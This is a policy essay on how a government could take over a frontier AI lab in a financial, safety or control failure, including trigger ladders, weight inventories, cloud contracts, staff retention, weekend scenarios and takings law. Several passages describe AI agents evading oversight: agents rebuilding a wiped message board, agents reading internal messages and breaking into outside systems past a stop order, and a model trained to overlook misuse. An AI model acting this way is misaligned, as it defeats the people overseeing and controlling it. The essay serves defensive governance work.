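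Tests of what a model can do give earlier warning, but somebody has to run them and decide what counts as dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Commerce Department would license independent evaluators, who would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Anthropic's draft has the same time limit but would let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects auditors under that system to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. A receivership trigger should not depend on an evaluator the lab can replace, just as a bank may not choose its examiner for being lenient.

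Outside auditors may soon be common even without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors' reports could help a regulator decide what to investigate, but an auditor's opinion alone would be a weak basis for removing a company's board.

Incidents inside the lab are more concrete than test scores, but people have to notice them. The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That deadline might not have shortened the two months OpenAI's engineers took to understand their agents' odd traffic. A better rule would require companies to report unexplained network activity by AI agents within a few days, even if they don't yet know whether it is serious.

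Control failure is the hardest case, and the bills barely address it. The Kill Switch Act deals mostly with systems that do things their developer or operator did not intend. If two founders tell a model to break into legislators' messages and it does, it has done what its operators intended. The FRONTIER Act covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but the founders would be directing this one. The model's actions might count as help with a cyber weapon, but stealing messages would be unlikely to injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.

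Congress could look for signs that a small group had escaped the company's controls. The company would keep records of who used its most capable models and send copies to an outside body that the founders could not overrule. Missing records would raise questions, and deliberately altered ones would be strong evidence of concealment. Replacing a critical director would be weaker evidence, since owners replace directors for many lawful reasons.

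The most reliable triggers for a takeover are failures to obey, because an outsider can establish them without settling how dangerous the model is. A company ignores a stop order, cannot account for its copies of the weights, or turns an examiner away. But these triggers work only if the government already has the power to inspect the company and give it orders. The bills before Congress would create much of that power, so a receivership law would make more sense as an addition to one of them than as a substitute.

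### A ladder for one lab

The government could combine these triggers in a ladder modeled on prompt corrective action, the rules that force bank regulators to respond as a bank's capital falls. It could take mild steps on weak evidence and reserve a takeover for strong evidence. The ladder below is illustrative, and its numbers would need testing against real companies. Its financial ratio is cash plus contracted income for the next 12 months, divided by payments due in that time.

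| Step | Financial trigger | Safety trigger | Control trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | Ratio below 1.25 | An agent enters a system without permission | A gap appears in the usage records | The lab reports weekly and explains the problem |
| 2. Examine | Ratio below 1.0 | The lab cannot explain the incident within 72 hours | The lab cannot explain the gap within 72 hours | Examiners enter and list every copy of the weights |
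| 3. Freeze | Ratio below 0.5 | The lab misses a deadline in a stop order or cannot find a copy | Managers alter records or refuse examiners | For up to seven days, nobody may copy, sell or delete weights, and examiners may suspend internal use |
| 4. Take over | The lab misses major payments and finds no acceptable rescuer | A separate team confirms that serious danger continues | A separate team confirms serious misuse or obstruction | A court may appoint a conservator or receiver |

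Suppose a lab has $20 billion in cash, $36 billion of contracted income for the coming year and $35 billion of payments due. Its ratio of cash plus contracted income to payments due is 1.6. A rival then gives away a similar model, and the lab's contracted income halves to $18 billion. The ratio falls to about 1.1, which triggers weekly reporting.

Over the next three months the lab receives $4.5 billion and pays out $8.75 billion, which leaves $15.75 billion in cash. More customers leave, so contracted income for the following year is now $12 billion. With payments still at $35 billion a year, the ratio is about 0.8. Examiners arrive, list the weights and prepare for a possible sale. After another three months the lab has $10 billion in cash and $6 billion of contracted income, and the ratio has fallen below 0.5. The government now bars any sale of the weights for seven days, which gives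 time to find money or a buyer. The managers keep their jobs because the lab is still paying its bills. The government would have to make a new finding to extend the freeze.

If investors had put in $20 billion when the ratio was 0.8, the ratio would have risen to almost 1.4. A law requiring a takeover at 1.0 would have forced the seizure of a company that was about to recover. Few banks could raise a third of their assets in new capital in a week, but a popular AI developer might, so a low ratio should trigger preparation for a takeover rather than automatic seizure.

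The safety column could produce a different kind of false alarm. Suppose monitors see an AI agent sending several terabytes from the lab's most secure network to a server nobody recognises. After 72 hours, staff still cannot say what the server is or whether it holds a copy of the weights, so examiners freeze the weights and suspend internal use. Two days later, they learn that an engineer had asked the agent to back up the model to a new data centre and had entered the wrong address in the company's register. The freeze delays research and embarrasses the lab, but customers keep their service and the board stays in place.

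False alarms would probably be common, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose monitors review 1,000 harmless oddities and one real escape a year, catch 95 per cent of real escapes, and wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless events. On average they would raise about ten false alarms a year and roughly one true one, so any particular alarm would have about a 9 per cent chance of being real. If a separate team then checked each alarm with the same accuracy, an alarm it confirmed would have about a 90 per cent chance of being real.

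This is why the ladder requires a separate second check before a takeover. However, two checks in a row would miss about 10 per cent of real escapes instead of 5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the teams make independent mistakes. If both relied on the same faulty records, the second check would add very little.

One **missed case** is a lab whose founders use their model against legislators, working through approved accounts and labelling the project "defensive security research". The lab keeps complete records, welcomes examiners and holds twice as much cash as it needs, and its agents act only with the founders' permission, so it never reaches even the first step.

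Examiners who read a random sample of the records might find a short project, but two people could hide one among millions of entries. An employee who recognised a legislator's name would have a better chance of exposing it. Whistleblower protection, which the Center for AI Policy included in its model law, may therefore do more against a control failure than another numerical threshold. An employee's report should be enough to bring in examiners and protect the records immediately, but not to put the company under government control without other evidence.

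## Could a receiver run a frontier AI lab?

A court can give a receiver the legal powers of a lab's directors overnight. But the lab's main asset is a file that insiders can copy, most of its machines may belong to other companies, and its engineers can resign. A well-prepared receiver could probably stop a model, or keep an existing service running for some months, but would find it much harder to keep the lab at the frontier.

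### Finding and guarding the weights

A frontier model exists in many copies before any customer uses it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training runs the same weights on many chips at once, and that developers save checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished model) during training. The lab then makes backups and sends the finished model to the data centres that serve customers.

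Some copies of the lab's models may be on systems that the lab cannot enter. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to other companies' models and runs them in separate accounts. The models' developers cannot access those accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. A receiver with every password at the lab would still need Amazon's help to inspect or delete those copies.

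Copying a model is also quick. Barnett puts the weights of the largest freely available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying them over a ten-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes, and a closed model five times that size would take just over an hour.

This is why a receiver cannot prove that no copy remains after a seizure. If it finds 300 copies and deletes 299, it cannot tell from the last one whether there was a 301st. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. Even tamper-proof records of the training run would not rule out another copy, because someone could reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the chips give off. This would be much easier for the developer's own staff than for an outsider, and a copy might have left the building before anyone started watching.

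Barnett mainly asks how a country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted a dangerous model, which is a very high standard. A receiver selling a bankrupt lab can accept some doubt. The doubt matters far more in a safety failure, because a model that needed 10,000 chips or more to train may run on a few.

Controlling the access keys is often more useful to a receiver than holding the machines. If the lab encrypts its stored weights, a computer needs a key to unlock them before it can run the model. A receiver who takes over the key system can therefore make most stored copies useless to anyone who relied on it. This does not disable copies saved without encryption, or stop someone from using a key they exported earlier. Access logs are the best guide to where to search, because they show who opened the files and how much data left the network. But a clean log is weak evidence if the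 suspect also ran the logging system.

A takeover could cause a leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025, so a lab's weights may well still be secure when the receiver arrives. Dozens of newcomers will then need passwords, some of the security team may be leaving, and angry employees will have a motive to take something with them. People may assume that a large transfer, which would normally set off an alarm, is part of the takeover, because accountants and lawyers will also be copying records.

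The receiver can reduce this risk by blocking transfers of weights before announcing anything, and by giving newcomers access to business records but not to the models. Bidders for a failed bank study its loans in a data room, and bidders for a lab should likewise be able to test the model as customers do, without receiving the weights until the sale closes. A government receiver might even improve security in one respect because, according to the report, governments have access to classified threat intelligence that developers lack.

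### Renting the machines

Most of the chips that a receiver of Anthropic would need belong to the company's suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. It owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the suppliers deliver it. It also rents capacity from SpaceX. Even the data centres it is setting up for itself will use partners' sites and leased equipment, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

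OpenAI also rents much of its computing power. Google is the main exception among the leading developers, because it designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. A receiver for Google's AI lab would first have to separate it from the rest of the company.

A lab's dependence on cloud companies can help a receiver, because those companies can disconnect machines without help from the lab's staff. The Cairo Review predicts that control over model releases will end up divided among labs, cloud providers and governments. In an emergency, the cloud providers may be the first people a receiver should call.

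Anthropic's cloud contracts would give a receiver a stable supply of computing power but very little flexibility. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic can end the three big cloud agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. So a receiver who switched off a dangerous model would lose its revenue but still owe the minimum payments. A power to repudiate contracts, like the FDIC's, would let the receiver avoid those payments at the suppliers' expense.

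The SpaceX agreements have the opposite problem. Once their initial periods end in early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. Bank law stops most counterparties from ending a contract during the first 90 days of a receivership. If an AI law copied that rule but let the notice period run at the same time, SpaceX could give notice on the first day and withdraw its chips on the ninety-first. The law would need to prevent the notice period from starting until the protected period ends. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. The move would also require engineers who understand the software Anthropic built to divide work among several kinds of chip.

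Several suppliers have other claims on the lab. Google and Amazon are shareholders and customers of Anthropic as well as competitors. Together they have agreed to provide up to $35 billion in further financing. Much of Google's portion depends on revenue targets, and Amazon's depends on milestones for computing capacity. A lab in serious trouble would probably miss some of these, so the money might not be available when a receiver needed it. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans. Zinner notes that when they fall due, Amazon can choose to recover them by paying Anthropic less under certain commercial agreements.

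A receiver also has to pay the daily bills. Forlini reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about $62 million a day, and took in $11.6 billion of revenue, or about $127 million a day. The compute bill is rising fast. Zinner expects the SpaceX agreements alone to cost about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $100 million a day, once all the capacity arrives.

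In a safety or control failure, the lab might be able to pay for its own receivership. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which would cover both of those compute bills for about two years with no revenue, though its other commitments are growing too. After a financial failure, the cash would be gone. Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time while its compute commitments remain. That is a little like a bank run, but a lab's receiver would usually have more time, because departing customers take away future income, while depositors take cash the bank needs today.

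### Will the engineers stay?

A receiver can take over employment contracts but cannot make employees do good work. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that coercion would therefore destroy much of what the government wanted to control.

The argument follows an imagined dispute in which the government forces Anthropic to retrain its Claude model. At first everyone stays, but they stop working late, write more defensive memos and take twice as long to finish the job. Then three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Their teams have to reorganise, and other projects slip. Investors worry about what the government will do next, so the lab struggles to raise money for its compute bills. The government guarantees the bills in return for board seats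 and more classified work, which requires security clearances and slows research further. As the shares fall, people who joined for the money leave too. By the end, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

Several facts make this plausible. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Many leading researchers are already rich, so a bonus may not persuade them to stay. Their replacements would also have no written recipe for a frontier model to follow. Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars to join it but had still not caught up with the leading labs when jhallard wrote in early 2026. That is good evidence that highly paid researchers don't automatically make a good team, but weaker evidence of how quickly an existing team falls apart.

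Creditors would lose too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes AI startups' assets as mostly intangible or human capital, and a receiver could not recover the value of employees who had left.

The nearest real test came on Friday 17 November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving few details. The board had the legal power to dismiss him. By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's cloud supplier and largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

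The revolt supports jhallard's point that legal control of a lab can collapse over a weekend if the staff have somewhere else to go and the new employer has enough chips. It is weaker evidence about what happens after people leave, because the threat worked and hardly anyone had to leave. The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since his dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. A conservator could preserve such a sale and publish a judge's reasons for the takeover, but a receiver closing an insolvent lab could offer its staff much less.

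Mass resignation is a far weaker threat if the receiver's aim is to stop a model. OpenAI's directors needed the lab to keep working, but a receiver in a safety failure may only need to turn the machines off and secure the weights. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) suggests that a lab put a security operations centre, a team that usually works around the clock, in charge of restricting a dangerous model. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people once holidays and illness are included. A receiver that needed 20 such desks for security, cloud accounts and incident response would need about 100 people. Many of them would not be the researchers who design the next model, and the government could train some outsiders in advance.

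The reply is weaker if the service has to stay open, because attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards and someone who understands the model has to respond. Fixing a safety failure may also require the alignment researchers, and jhallard expects them to leave first.

But staff might stay if they agreed with the takeover. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought the labs were racing towards self-improving systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, stayed, though he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent. People with such views might help a receiver who was trying to make a system safe, but they would be less likely to help an official who wanted to remove its safeguards, the case jhallard has in mind.

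Retention bonuses are still worth offering because they are cheap compared with compute. Paying 200 people $5 million each to stay would cost $1 billion, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 16 days in the second quarter.

### A model loses value quickly

If the research team leaves, the receiver still has the existing model, but jhallard expects a seized model to fall behind the best commercial ones within three months. Within a year, people might be able to run something better at home. A bridge bank can last two years, with extensions to five. A lab's receiver who took that long would have customers and contracts to sell, but the model might be almost worthless.

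After a financial failure, the receiver has to either sell the lab within weeks, probably to a competitor, or keep paying for its research as a permanent public owner would.

A model's price can fall faster than the danger it poses. A model that can break into a hospital's network can still do so after a better model appears, unless the hospital has fixed the weaknesses. But guarding one lab's copy becomes less useful once anyone can download an equally capable model.

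Automation could make much of this argument obsolete. jhallard accepts that researchers' bargaining power is shrinking, because every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making that automation its core business plan. Governments find it hard to control 200 researchers with rare skills, but they have plenty of experience with companies run by 15 executives. jhallard suggests a patient government might wait until a lab works that way. But the judgement of the last 50 researchers may be the hardest thing to automate, in which case they would keep a lot of power.

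A more automated lab would be easier to take over, but it would also be more dangerous if left alone. Founders who wanted to misuse it would need fewer human accomplices, so fewer people could report them. After a safety failure, the receiver might have no one to run the lab except the AI agents that had caused the failure. A stolen copy of the lab's AI would also be more useful to the thief if it could carry out AI research by itself.

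### A weekend takeover when the money runs out

In a fictional scenario, a lab rents machines from three cloud companies, and its customers include 400 hospitals. Congress has passed a law that lets an agency freeze the lab's weights for up to seven days without warning. A judge must then decide whether to appoint a receiver or conservator.

At 5 p.m. on Friday the lab misses a $900 million payment, and its last possible rescuer drops out. Examiners have been on site for three months, so they already have a list of the model weights and a group of approved bidders. The board agrees to a receivership, and a judge signs the order at 6 p.m.

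By 7 p.m. the receiver has the directors' powers, and security staff have blocked all transfers of weights. The receiver then calls the cloud companies. They would normally be entitled to switch off machines that nobody is paying for, but the law requires them to keep the machines running as long as the receiver pays for new usage. The lab takes in $60 million a day and spends $100 million a day on compute, so it loses $40 million a day before paying any staff. The receiver will need about $100 million to reach Monday morning and would need $3.6 billion to get through a 90-day sale. It needs a source of cash like the FDIC's in place before Friday.

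At 9 a.m. on Saturday the receiver meets the staff, whose shares are probably worthless. Recruiters from two rivals have already called most of the research team. The receiver offers 150 people bonuses for staying 90 days. That afternoon, bidders test the model and read the main contracts.

The sealed bids arrive at 3 p.m. on Sunday. The highest is from the lab's largest competitor, and a much lower one is from investors who have never run a lab. At a failed bank, the rule that the FDIC must choose the cheapest option for its fund would favour the competitor. The receiver rejects both bids and moves the business into a bridge company at 8 p.m., and the hospitals' software connects as usual on Monday.

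Most of the bank procedure also applies to an AI lab. It fails at the auction, because the highest bidder may be a buyer who would gain too much control over AI. Reopening on Monday would also reassure the lab's customers less than it reassured Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, who had a reason to stay because the government guaranteed their deposits. The lab's customers may still look for another supplier, because no one can guarantee that the model will keep improving.

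### A weekend takeover when agents are out of control

This time the lab has plenty of cash. At 3 p.m. on Friday, a second team of examiners confirms that the lab's AI agents are still breaking into other companies' computers, a day after a stop order's deadline. The agents can read the lab's internal messages, so officials plan the next steps by phone and on paper. Unlike a bank's loans, the agents could react to the news that a receiver is coming. OpenAI's agents, for example, rebuilt their message board after staff had wiped it.

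At 3:30 p.m. the cloud companies block transfers out of the research network and save its logs. Ten minutes later they shut down the machines running the agents. The managers find out at 4 p.m. A bank's managers usually find out much earlier, because the FDIC needs their records to prepare a sale.

Customers have been using the same model, so at 5 p.m. officials restrict it to hospitals and emergency services on a list that the lab drew up in advance. O'Brien and colleagues recommend such lists, but in one of their hypothetical cases the company cuts off even the approved customers because attackers could break into those accounts. Here, examiners discover at 7 p.m. that an intruder is using a hospital's password. They move the hospitals to an older model, and a few departments that cannot use it go back to working by hand.

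Engineers spend the night comparing the lab's list of weights with the cloud companies' records. By 10 a.m. on Saturday they have found 212 of the 214 listed copies, along with five that nobody had listed. One of the missing copies turns out to be on a broken drive, and they never find the other.

A bank's receiver would hope to have a buyer by Sunday evening, but selling this lab would only pass the danger to a new owner. The judge is not ready to rule, because the lab's experts say an employee told the agents to break in. The hearing moves to Wednesday, and the freeze stays in place until then. On Monday the managers still have their jobs but cannot use the weights, and the cloud companies still expect their minimum payments.

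In this case the weekend ends with a shutdown but no receiver. That may be enough for the first few days. If the judge later finds that the managers cannot be trusted to repair the system, a conservator can take over then, on the basis of better evidence.

### A weekend takeover when founders misuse their lab

Suppose two founders have been using their lab's best model to read legislators' private messages. An employee reports them, and an outside body's copy of the usage records shows that someone has altered the lab's version. A separate team confirms the misuse. A judge approves a freeze without notice, and officials schedule it for 2 a.m. on Saturday, when both founders are likely to be asleep.

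The cloud companies suspend the founders' accounts and every other account that can grant access. At 2:10 a.m. an automatic process restores one of these accounts, and an engineer notices 20 minutes later. At ten gigabits a second, someone could copy 1.5 terabytes in that time. A bank's receiver would rarely risk losing the main asset so quickly.

The judge hears the founders at 2 p.m. and appoints a conservator at 6 p.m. The bank rule that transfers shareholders' and directors' powers to the conservator is very useful here, because the founders hold most of the votes and could otherwise use them to replace the board.

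The founders still have influence over the staff. At 8 p.m. one of them publishes a letter calling the takeover political, and a rival offers to hire the whole company. By noon on Sunday, 60 per cent of the researchers have threatened to leave. OpenAI's board gave way in a similar position. The conservator publishes as much of the evidence as the judge allows and concentrates on keeping the security and operations teams, because the lab can still serve the hospitals without its next model.

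Customers notice nothing on Monday, so for them this is the smoothest of the takeovers. But the founders may have trained the model to obey them or to overlook misuse by certain accounts, and testing cannot fully rule that out. Until investigators know more, the conservator should not rely on the lab's own AI agents to search its records.

### What a lab's resolution plan would contain

A resolution plan like those that large banks file would speed up much of the work on these weekends. O'Brien and colleagues describe many of the parts such a plan would need, including plans for shutting models down, fallback systems and clear responsibilities for staff. They wrote their framework for managers who want to act, but a receivership plan also has to work when the managers refuse to help.

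| Part of the plan | What it should contain | How examiners could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | The location, version and key holder of every copy, including checkpoints, backups and copies on other companies' systems | Search randomly chosen storage for unlisted copies |
| Critical customers | Organisations that a sudden stop could endanger, with emergency contacts | Ask some of them how long they could manage without the model |
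| Fallback models | An older or rival model for each critical use, with enough chips to run it | Switch a few customers over for a day |
| Key staff | The people needed to secure, run or stop the systems, their deputies, and private phone numbers | Run an exercise without the executives |
| Contract clauses | Suppliers continue if paid, hand over logs and accept a transfer to a new owner | Have each supplier confirm the terms |
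| Shutdown and transfer | The steps for stopping a model or moving it to a new operator, and who can carry out each one | Shut down a real system and time it |

The inventory is the most important part and the hardest to check. Suppose a lab has 5,000 places where it could store weights, and careless record-keeping has left unlisted copies in 100 of them. If examiners search 100 places at random, they have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one unlisted copy. If a founder has instead hidden a single copy, their chance is 2 per cent. Random searches can expose careless record-keeping, but finding a deliberately hidden copy takes informants, outside records or luck.

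The list of critical customers should be short. If hospitals and emergency services use 4 per cent of a lab's capacity, a rival with a little spare capacity could take them all, but it could not take every customer. Customers can also prepare on their own. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). A hospital could also avoid depending on one provider by testing a second model before it needs one, though it would have to pay for the extra tests.

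Customer contracts matter as well as supplier contracts. O'Brien and colleagues want labs to reserve the right to restrict a model, so that an emergency order does not lead to a dispute over breach of contract. A receiver would need the same right, and customers would need to know which restrictions to expect.

Shutdown should have several levels. Those in the framework range from limiting how many requests a customer can make to withdrawing the model, cutting the power and destroying the weights. A receiver can reverse most of these within hours. Destroying the weights is permanent and may also destroy evidence, so the plan should require the judge to approve it separately. The plan should also require regular shutdown practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is unproven until someone has used or tested it.

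The finished plan would be very valuable to a thief because it would list the location of every copy and who holds the keys. The lab and the agency should keep the locations and the key holders' names in separate encrypted files, and give different people access to each. Officials would have to reach at least two people before they could use the plan in an emergency, so the exercises should include a case where one of them can't be reached at night.

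## Would a takeover survive in court?

The owners of a seized lab would almost certainly sue. They could argue that officials had no authority to seize it, that the government owed them compensation, that they should have had a hearing first, or that the takeover violated their freedom of speech. No court has ruled on the takeover of an AI developer, so the best evidence comes from rulings on seizures of steel mills, coal mines, a laundry and failed banks. These rulings suggest that Congress could make a takeover lawful. But the government might have to pay the owners of a solvent lab billions of dollars, which it does not have to do when it seizes a bank.

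### Why a president would need Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills a few hours before American steelworkers were due to strike. The companies' presidents stayed on and ran the mills for the government. The companies sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that the seizure was unlawful.

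A president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and the Court found it in neither. The government argued that the president was acting as commander in chief, but the Court replied that seizing private property to settle a labour dispute was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers". Two statutes did allow seizures under certain conditions, including the Defense Production Act, which still had a requisition power at the time. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions and complained that the act's procedure was too "cumbersome" for the crisis.

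A president who seized an AI lab by order today would have even less legal authority to rely on, because the requisition power lapsed in 1953. In his separate opinion in *Youngstown v. Sawyer*, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" when a president acts against the will of Congress. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would make its own procedure the only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it passed, a president who seized a lab on those grounds without following that procedure would be in the weak position Jackson described.

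Officials might instead try to stretch an old law, such as the emergency power over radio equipment. Rozenshtein notes that courts distrust claims of vast authority based on ambiguous wording, an approach called the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. A takeover goes much further than a system of approving AI models before release, and Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the doctrine would require new legislation even for such a system.

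An unlawful seizure could still do lasting damage before a court ended it. The steel companies won in the trial court after about three weeks, but an appeals court suspended that ruling, and the final decision came eight weeks after the seizure. A steel mill can be returned intact after eight weeks, but in that time an AI lab could lose much of its research team, and officials could copy its weights.

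### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, even if it later gives the property back. In May 1943 the federal government seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. It required the mines to fly the American flag and post placards reading "United States Property!", and it held the Pewee Coal Company's mine until October. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the seizure of Pewee's mine was a taking.

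The justices disagreed about how much the government owed. The mine had lost $36,128.96 during the seizure, and a lower court awarded the company $2,241.26 of that, mainly for a wage increase that a government board had ordered. Four justices thought that a government running a business should normally bear its losses and keep its profits, like any other proprietor. Four others would have awarded nothing. Justice Stanley Reed cast the deciding vote for the $2,241.26, but only because the government had caused that part of the loss.

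For an AI lab, the difference could be billions of dollars. The lab that ran out of money in the earlier scenario was losing $40 million a day, or $3.6 billion over a 90-day receivership. On the four justices' view, the government would bear all of that loss unless the owners had agreed otherwise. On Reed's view, it would owe only the losses it had added, which would be $180 million if the receiver spent an extra $2 million a day on security.

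Ordering a business to stop costs the government much less than running it. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping their miners would move to copper mines. The order lasted until June 1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing, partly because it had never taken possession of the mines. The government had estimated that losing the case could cost it $30 million to $60 million.

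By the same reasoning, the government could probably order a lab to switch off a dangerous model without compensating the lab. A seven-day freeze on copying or selling weights also looks more like the gold-mine order than the coal seizure, since the board's order, once amended, stopped mine owners from selling certain machinery without permission. Officials would therefore have a financial reason to prefer an order to a takeover, even when they had good evidence that the managers would disobey the order.

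### Why the owners of seized banks get nothing

Saratoga Savings and Loan opened in California in 1983 with federal deposit insurance. In November 1989 federal regulators put it into conservatorship and occupied its offices. The following June they liquidated most of it. Its owner asked for compensation, relying on a Supreme Court rule that a permanent physical occupation of property is always a taking. The Court had applied that rule even to cable television equipment on a landlord's building.

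The Federal Circuit rejected the claim in *California Housing Securities, Inc. v. United States* (1992). An owner's right to compensation for an occupation depends on having had the right to keep the government out. Saratoga had given up that right by choosing to enter a heavily regulated business, knowing that regulators could seize it on certain grounds. In return, it had received six years of deposit insurance. The court contrasted Saratoga with Pewee Coal, which had decided to mine coal before the seizure scheme "appeared suddenly".

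The Federal Circuit also applied this reasoning to national banks in *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), even though the regulator may have been wrong to close the bank. In June 1985 the Comptroller of the Currency inspected Golden Pacific National Bank after an informant's tip. The Comptroller decided that certificates the bank treated as customers' investments were really deposits owed to them. Rumours of the inspection started a run, and the Comptroller closed the bank. Its owner insisted that it had been solvent. The court said that a mistaken closure may violate due process but is not a taking. The right to due process does not by itself entitle anyone to money.

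Bank owners therefore carry much of the risk of a regulator's mistake. That may be tolerable in banking, where owners know the rules and examiners have decades of practice. It would be harder to justify in AI, because officials would be judging evidence that few people understand. Under the assumptions in the earlier false-alarm example, about one in ten alarms confirmed by a second team would still be false.

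The government has a strong record in these cases, but they still take a long time. Regulators seized Franklin Savings Association in February 1990. A lower court called the litigation that followed a "mass litigation odyssey", a phrase quoted in *Franklin Savings Corporation v. United States*, the Justice Department's brief opposing the owner's appeal. An AI lab's founders could afford to litigate for just as long.

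### Could a licence put an AI lab in a bank's position?

Congress could require frontier developers to hold a licence and make every licence holder accept the possibility of receivership. The government would then argue that a lab, like Saratoga, had known the terms and agreed to them. This is the most promising way to avoid paying compensation, but an existing lab would have a good reply if it was in business before the law passed, as Pewee was.

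Whether a takeover would survive in court depends partly on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety and environmental data, which it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The agency could use the data when considering competitors' products and could disclose some of it to the public. Model weights would probably qualify as trade secrets, because developers keep them confidential and gain an advantage from them.

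But the Court refused compensation for data that Monsanto had submitted from October 1978 onwards, when a new law spelled out what the agency could do with such data. Although Monsanto had been in the business long before then, the Court applied the rules in force when the company submitted each set of data.

Congress could do the same by applying a receivership law only to models that a lab trains after the law takes effect. Frontier models lose value within months, so the law would soon cover most of a lab's valuable weights. The lab could still argue that it had signed leases, and investors had bought shares, under the old rules. It could also object that losing control of the whole company is a far greater sacrifice than sharing safety data.

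Boyd explains in the *Indiana Law Journal* that the Court did require compensation where the government had explicitly assured companies that their data would stay confidential. If a regulator collected technical secrets on the promise that only examiners would see them, and a receiver later showed them to bidders, the developer might have a new claim. The licence should specify from the start who could receive the information after a takeover.

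*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a later case about raisins, is a bigger obstacle. A federal marketing programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 per cent in one year. The government argued that this was a fair condition for being allowed to sell the rest. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that selling produce across state lines is ordinary business, so the government cannot withhold permission until growers give up their constitutional rights. According to the case summary *Takings Clause*, the Court distinguished Monsanto's case partly because raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous.

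A court would therefore have to decide whether a frontier model is more like a pesticide or a box of raisins. The government could point to AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems. The lab could reply that most customers use its model to write code and answer emails. Congress could help the government by writing specific evidence of danger into the law and limiting the licence requirement to the most capable developers.

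It would also help if the licence gave the lab something of value. Saratoga received deposit insurance, whereas an AI licence might only let a company continue what it was already doing. Congress could offer licensed labs a cap on some kinds of liability, or a public credit line to keep their services running in a receivership. If the deal were optional, the lab's consent would be much more convincing, but the founders most likely to misuse their systems could decline.

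A lab that accepted receivership in exchange for a liability cap could sue if Congress then removed the cap. In a later savings-and-loan case, the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that Congress had breached the government's contract by passing a law that took away benefits regulators had promised.

A licence based on consent also has to make clear who needs one. Many proposals would cover a model once its training uses a certain amount of computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that this is hard to measure because developers would have to know, for example, whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. They would regulate the company instead, perhaps once its yearly spending on AI research passed a threshold. That suits receivership, because a receiver takes over a company rather than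 a single model. A company would also struggle to claim that it didn't know the law applied to it, since it knows its own spending.

A licence would probably reduce what the government had to pay, especially for newer models. But courts are unlikely to treat licensed AI labs like banks soon, because the bank decisions rest on a very long history of close supervision that AI does not have.

### What a takeover could cost without a licence

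The army's takeover of a family laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, is the most useful guide to the price of a temporary seizure. The army ran Kimball Laundry from November 1942 until March 1946. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the brothers who owned the business stayed on as manager. The laundry had no other way to serve its regular customers, so it stopped serving them. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent and $45,776.03 for unusual damage to the plant.

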